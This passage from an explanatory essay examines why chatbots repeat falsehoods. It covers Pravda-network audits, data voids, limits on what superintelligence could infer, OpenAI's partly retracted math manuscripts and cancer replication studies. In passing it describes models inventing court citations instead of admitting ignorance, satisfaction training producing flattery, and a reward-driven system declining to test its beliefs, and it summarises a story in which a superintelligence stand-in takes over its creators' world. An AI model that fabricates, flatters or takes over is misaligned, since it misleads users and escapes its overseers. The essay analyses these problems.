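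NewsGuard's choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining difference. A third of its prompts asked for help spreading a falsehood, and a chatbot that writes a propaganda article on request has not necessarily been misled. About 150 answers repeated a falsehood, but only 56 linked to a site in the Pravda network. The others may have drawn on the network through training or uncited searches, or on other sources that made the same claims. NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

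The Harvard study used only 13 prompts, so a slightly different set could have given a noticeably different rate. Each prompt accounts for 32 of the 416 answers, or nearly 8 percent. The overall figure would have been the same if all four chatbots had linked to Pravda every time they answered one of the prompts and never for the others.

Alyukov and colleagues found that links to the Pravda network were concentrated in answers to questions on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. They attribute this to data voids, a term Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft introduced for search queries with few good results. If they are right, a chatbot cites Pravda because its search finds little else, and the network has not changed what the model learned in training. The remedy would be better reporting on those subjects, or a chatbot that warns users when its only sources are poor.

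The data-void explanation fits the evidence better than large-scale corruption of training data, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles on every available subject will become almost the only source on some of them, whether or not it targeted them. Osmanovic Thunström deliberately created a data void by inventing a word, then filled it with four short texts before anyone else could.

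Neither audit measures how often ordinary users receive such claims, because the questions in both were about subjects on which Russian disinformation already existed. If one question in a thousand is about a subject with almost no sources except planted pages, and a chatbot repeats the planted claim in a third of its answers to those questions, then one answer in 3,000 is false for this reason. An audit made up entirely of such questions would find a rate of 33 percent.

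Individual cases are an even poorer guide to frequency. Bixonimania and "vegetative electron microscopy" prove that false text on a web page can end up in a chatbot's answer, but they became known because they were absurd enough to recognise and report. There would have been little reason to report a fake disease that chatbots ignored, and a wrong drug dose in an ordinary-looking paper might never be noticed, so the known cases could overstate the problem or understate it. To measure how often it happens, researchers would need to take a random sample of the questions people ask, check the answers against reliable records and trace the false ones to their sources.

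## Whether a superintelligent system would escape bad data

A more capable chatbot would presumably have noticed that the second bixonimania paper thanked Professor Sideshow Bob. It is less clear what greater intelligence could do about a falsehood that contains no such clue. According to the strong claim, it could do nothing. The reasoning behind that claim has four steps:

1. A system's beliefs about the world depend on its evidence.
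2. Some of that evidence is missing, and some of it is false.
3. Intelligence alone cannot supply the missing evidence or expose the false evidence.
4. Even a superintelligent system will therefore state falsehoods with confidence.

### Where the argument breaks

Beliefs about mathematics mostly don't depend on evidence, so a system can prove a theorem or count the Ds in DEEPSEEK without any record of the answer. For subjects that do depend on evidence, such as birthdays, what a system can learn depends largely on whether it is limited to its training text or can obtain more information. If a date appears only in an unscanned parish register, a system limited to its training text will never learn it, but one that can send an email could ask the parish to look it up.

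Some evidence will always be missing or false. A more intelligent system can infer some missing facts from indirect traces, such as a memoir that mentions Edda Quill's birthday party, but it cannot recover a fact that left no trace.

Even if the first three statements are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A system with no evidence about Quill's birthday can decline to answer. If it confidently states a false date, it either doesn't realize that it lacks the evidence or realizes this and answers anyway.

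Training can produce a system that answers even when it doesn't know the answer. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025) uses invented court cases as an example. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Lawyers' briefs cite cases and almost never admit to not knowing the precedent, so a model trained to predict them comes closer to the real text with an invented citation than with "I don't know". The supplement concludes that hallucination is both a limitation and a misalignment, since the model lacks the knowledge and also does something other than what the user wants.

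More intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct the misalignment, but different training might. According to the supplement, written in mid-2025, training for user satisfaction had not fixed hallucinations and had also produced flattery. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that developers have since made progress.

The argument for the strong claim must therefore also assume that the system can't detect when its evidence is missing or false. This is doubtful for data gaps, because a model could learn to treat a wide spread of probabilities as a sign of missing data. Something similar seems to happen in mathematics. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes an OpenAI model that reported it couldn't solve the hardest problem it faced, instead of writing a plausible but false solution. This example covers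 only one math problem, and Sequoia has invested in OpenAI.

The premise is more plausible for systematic errors, because there is no such spread when two hundred websites agree on vinegar baths. Larger models were also no better at rejecting the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues planted, so models don't seem to become more sceptical automatically as they get larger. A more careful system could still doubt the vinegar claim, because websites about home remedies often copy one another and are often wrong.

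A superintelligent system would have little reason to doubt a mistake from a source that is nearly always right. Suppose the clerk who registered a person's birth wrote 8 May instead of 9 May, and every later document repeated the error. If clerks make such a mistake once in 200 entries, a perfectly calibrated system would give 8 May a probability of 99.5 percent. If it stated 200 such dates as facts, it would on average be right about 199 and confidently wrong about one. To avoid that one falsehood without further evidence, it would have to hedge or abstain on all 200. Some confident falsehoods would therefore remain however intelligent the system became, but they could be rare.

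### How much a mind can infer from little data

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a commentary, is the best-known argument that intelligence can compensate for scarce data. In the story, a human race with an average IQ of 140 stands for a superintelligent AI. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, and over six weeks they transmit 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. After decades of analysis, physicists conclude that the bits depict objects in a universe with five dimensions. The senders, who stand for present-day humans, turn out to be slow and not very bright, and the humans in the story eventually learn enough about them to take over their world.

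In his commentary, Yudkowsky writes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

Thinking of a theory is much easier than knowing that it is true. Over a one-metre drop, the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory differ by no more than about a billionth of a metre, while a webcam pixel covers roughly a millimetre. The images therefore give almost no reason to prefer either theory. Yudkowsky allows for this by claiming only that the system would be considering general relativity, perhaps as less likely than Newton's theory. A well-calibrated system would treat general relativity as a possibility and not state it as fact.

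His fictional physicists also need new data to choose between theories. Two theories remain after the first message. The second message, ten years later, rules out one of them, and the third requires a major change to the other.

Yudkowsky accepts a theoretical limit on what can be inferred from data. On average, one bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, and a bit unrelated to a question reveals nothing about the answer. Picking one of 365 equally likely birthdays takes at least 8.5 bits of relevant information, and half a megabyte about something else won't help. He argues that people overlook a great many relevant bits, which is plausible, but a fictional civilisation can't show how many.

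Real examples have been less impressive. In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a 2009 online discussion, readers considered a program that had reportedly found physical laws in data. One objected that its makers had told it to look for quantities that stay constant, and had chosen the situation because that hint was useful there. A reply, evidently by Yudkowsky, agrees that the program doesn't support his claim about superintelligence and calls it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

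### Learning from the world

A system that can act doesn't have to get every answer from existing text. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that AI agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience, meaning the results of their own actions. David Silver led Google DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They expect this experience to "dwarf the scale of human data used in today’s systems", according to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*.

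One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, it learned through continual interaction with a formal proof system, which provided a check that human text does not. Physics World reports that Silver later told an audience in Heidelberg that the deepest question for AI is how it can learn to solve problems for itself, and that supplying human knowledge doesn't answer it. In *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply on a personal blog, Deniz (2026) agrees with the direction but thinks experience includes more than reward.

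Experience would quickly correct some of the falsehoods in the earlier experiments. A robot that baked cakes at 450°F would burn them, which would give it evidence that the temperature was too high.

A superintelligent system might not correct the claim that vinegar baths treat shingles. Shingles usually clears up within a few weeks anyway, so a system that recommended the baths would see most of its patients recover and could grow more confident with every case. To discover the mistake, it would have to compare patients who took the baths with similar patients who didn't, preferably assigned at random. If it were rewarded for patient satisfaction, it would have little reason to run that comparison.

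A system that learns from the world is not limited to human text, but to test a belief it still needs experience that would look different if the belief were false.

### How far data would hold a superintelligence back

Kevin Kelly objects in *Thinkism* that experiments take time, and faster thinking doesn't make cells divide or patients age any faster. Amodei accepts this in *Machines of Loving Grace* but expects the delays to shrink as AI designs better experiments and instruments. He predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. Even at that pace, the system would still have to wait years for some answers.

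In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, November 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagined a physics student who reached the frontier of the subject after reading 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 wouldn't make her superhuman, because they would mostly repeat what she knew. Lee suspected that AI systems would likewise level off near human performance on many tasks once they had absorbed what humans know. Going further would take trial and error, like Thomas Edison's tests of 1,600 materials for a light bulb filament.

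Lee put this to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher and author of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could avoid much of the testing by choosing designs that work despite uncertainty, like Lego bricks that fit together without being measured. This is a good answer for an engineer, who can choose which problem to solve. It doesn't help with a question such as whether a particular drug causes liver damage, because studying a more predictable drug wouldn't answer it.

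A reader of the essay objected in a comment that AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, had learned chess from scratch by playing against itself. This does show that a system can go beyond human knowledge without human examples. But AlphaZero had the complete rules of chess and could use them to determine who had won each game, whereas Edison had no complete set of rules from which to work out which filament would burn out.

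Lee was writing about whether AI could take over the world, not about false statements, and he accepts that AI may eventually surpass humans at almost all cognitive tasks. His argument explains why a superintelligent system might lack an answer, but not why it would give one anyway. Laforte, in *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*, argues that a system could do without testing only if it had infinite knowledge, which would take infinite computing power. That requirement is too strict, since an engineer can predict that a beam will hold without infinite knowledge. Laforte is right, at least, that people should test a fallible system's output before they trust it.

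### Which answers a system can check

How far a system could get beyond bad data depends heavily on the subject, because some fields have quick, easy ways to check answers and others have almost none.

| Subject | Available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Games | The rules, which determine who won | Weaknesses that no opponent has exploited yet |
| Software | Running the program on tests | Faults that no test covers |
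| Formal proof | A program that checks every step | A formal statement that differs from what the paper claims |
| Laboratory science | Repeating or varying the experiment | Faults that the repeats share, such as a contaminated cell line |
| Medicine without trials | Patient records | Differences between people who chose a treatment and people who didn't |
| History | Newly found documents and the dating of objects | Events that left no trace |
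| Forecasts | The outcome | Nothing, but it comes too late for the decision |

Mathematics is currently the clearest test of what a verifier adds. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that many of the proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors.

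OpenAI had to withdraw three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 more, with changes including repaired proofs and corrected claims.

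A wrong sign is a reasoning error that can occur without a data gap or a false source, so perfect training text might not have prevented it. A complete formal proof would have, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. The error also spread the way errors from AI-filled gaps do, when two manuscripts adopted a false result from a third.

Only about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that no computer has checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had been formally checked.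 The three withdrawals out of 722 are therefore a minimum and a poor guide to the true error rate.

OpenAI had been more cautious in August, when it published ten results by its Astra model. Lean had verified every step of all ten, Quartz (2026) reported. Six months earlier, OpenAI had posted attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. OpenAI had been confident in one of the attempts but then had to reclassify it as incorrect, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

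Formal checking can be quick compared with finding a proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model took 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify it. But the checker establishes only that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. A person still has to decide whether that statement is the one the manuscript claims to prove. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that a check in Lean also doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

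The release is evidence against Lee's expectation of a plateau, at least in mathematics, where the model seems to have answered questions that no human text had answered. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model can recognise when it doesn't know an answer. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If the model reported that it couldn't solve most of them, that would be good evidence that it can recognise this. But if it produced thousands of confident false proofs that somebody then discarded, the published collection would make it look much more reliable than it is.

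### A system that reads only published cancer studies

Checking a laboratory result can take months and cost a great deal of money. Suppose a superintelligent system could read every published preclinical cancer study (research on cells and animals that comes before tests on people), but couldn't run experiments and had no results from attempts to repeat the studies.

It could still find signs of trouble. Imagine ten studies of the same drug, each so small that it would have a 40 percent chance of detecting the effect if the published size of that effect were right. All ten report success. The chance of this is

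0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. The system could conclude that laboratories had left failures unpublished, adjusted their analyses until they worked, or both. It might also notice that the drug's effect shrinks as the studies get larger, or that two unrelated papers contain the same image. None of this would reveal which of the ten results were wrong, or whether the drug works at all.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, shows how such a system might have fared with real studies. *Challenges for Assessing Replicability in Preclinical Cancer Biology* (2021), by Timothy Errington and colleagues, reported that the data needed to calculate a study's chance of detecting its effect was publicly available for only 4 of the 193 experiments. No paper described its experiments in enough detail for the team to design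 a repeat without asking the original researchers. A system limited to the papers would therefore have lacked the numbers for the calculation above in nearly every case.

*Investigating the Replicability of Preclinical Cancer Biology* (2021) reports results from the 50 experiments, drawn from 23 papers, that the team managed to repeat. Where the original study had found an effect, the median effect in the repeats was 85 percent smaller, and 92 percent of the repeated effects were smaller than the originals. Of 97 such effects for which the original papers gave numbers, 39 (40 percent) passed at least three of five tests of successful replication.

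A careful reader could plausibly have guessed that most of the published effects were too large, and might even have guessed that about 40 percent would hold up. If it then gave each of the 97 effects a 40 percent chance, it would be well calibrated but would not know which 39 would hold up. That would still be much better than stating all 97 as facts.

Human experts were much too confident. For *Can Cancer Researchers Accurately Judge Whether Preclinical Reports Will Reproduce?* (2017), Daniel Benjamin, David Mandel and Jonathan Kimmelman asked cancer researchers to forecast the project's first six replications. On average, the researchers gave a 75 percent chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect. Five of the replications had results at the time, and none found such an effect. Researchers with more expertise in the specific topic made worse forecasts. Five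 studies are a small sample, but the result suggests that someone can know a literature very well and still trust it too much.

Only new experiments could establish whether a particular drug shrinks tumours in another laboratory's mice, or whether the original result depended on something the paper left out, such as what the mice ate. One failed repeat wouldn't be conclusive. Two thirds of the project's protocols needed changes after the work began, and the team couldn't make all of them. A superintelligent system could reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing the ones that best distinguish between the remaining explanations.

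### When a direct check is impossible or too late

Medicine often has plenty of patient records but no randomised trial. Such records once suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected women from heart disease. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a trial with more than 16,000 women, found that a common combined therapy increased the risk. The results probably differed partly because women who chose hormones tended to be healthier in other ways. A model trained on the earlier studies would have learned their systematic error, even though they appeared in good journals.

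Better reasoning might have caught some of that error. In *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (2008), Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed records from one of the large earlier studies as though it had been a trial, following women from the time they started treatment. The apparent protection largely disappeared. But Hernán's team already knew the trial's result. Before that result appeared in 2002, a system might have produced both analyses without a decisive reason to prefer the right one, though it could at least have reported that the answer depended on the method.

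A system could learn how far to trust its answers about history and the future even when it can't check the one somebody needs. It could make thousands of forecasts, wait for the outcomes, and measure its calibration. For history, developers could withhold some documents, have the system predict their contents, and compare the two. The withheld documents would teach it little about kinds of events that rarely left records, and its forecasting record could mislead it if the world changed. Still, developers can use these methods to train and measure a system's awareness of its ignorance without knowing every answer.

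### What AI researchers expect

About 60 percent of AI researchers who responded to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that the problems of factuality and trustworthiness would soon be solved. The association's presidential panel on the future of AI research received 475 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. "Soon" was not tied to a date, and trustworthiness covers more than false statements. Participation was voluntary, so the respondents may not represent the field.

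According to the panel's report, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered fewer than half of the SimpleQA questions correctly as of December 2024. Gemini 3 Pro did much better in the February 2026 test described earlier, so some of the evidence behind those doubts is out of date.

In the survey, 76 percent of respondents also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. Someone with that view could doubt that today's kind of model will ever become reliable and still expect a superintelligent system built differently to recognize when it lacks an answer.
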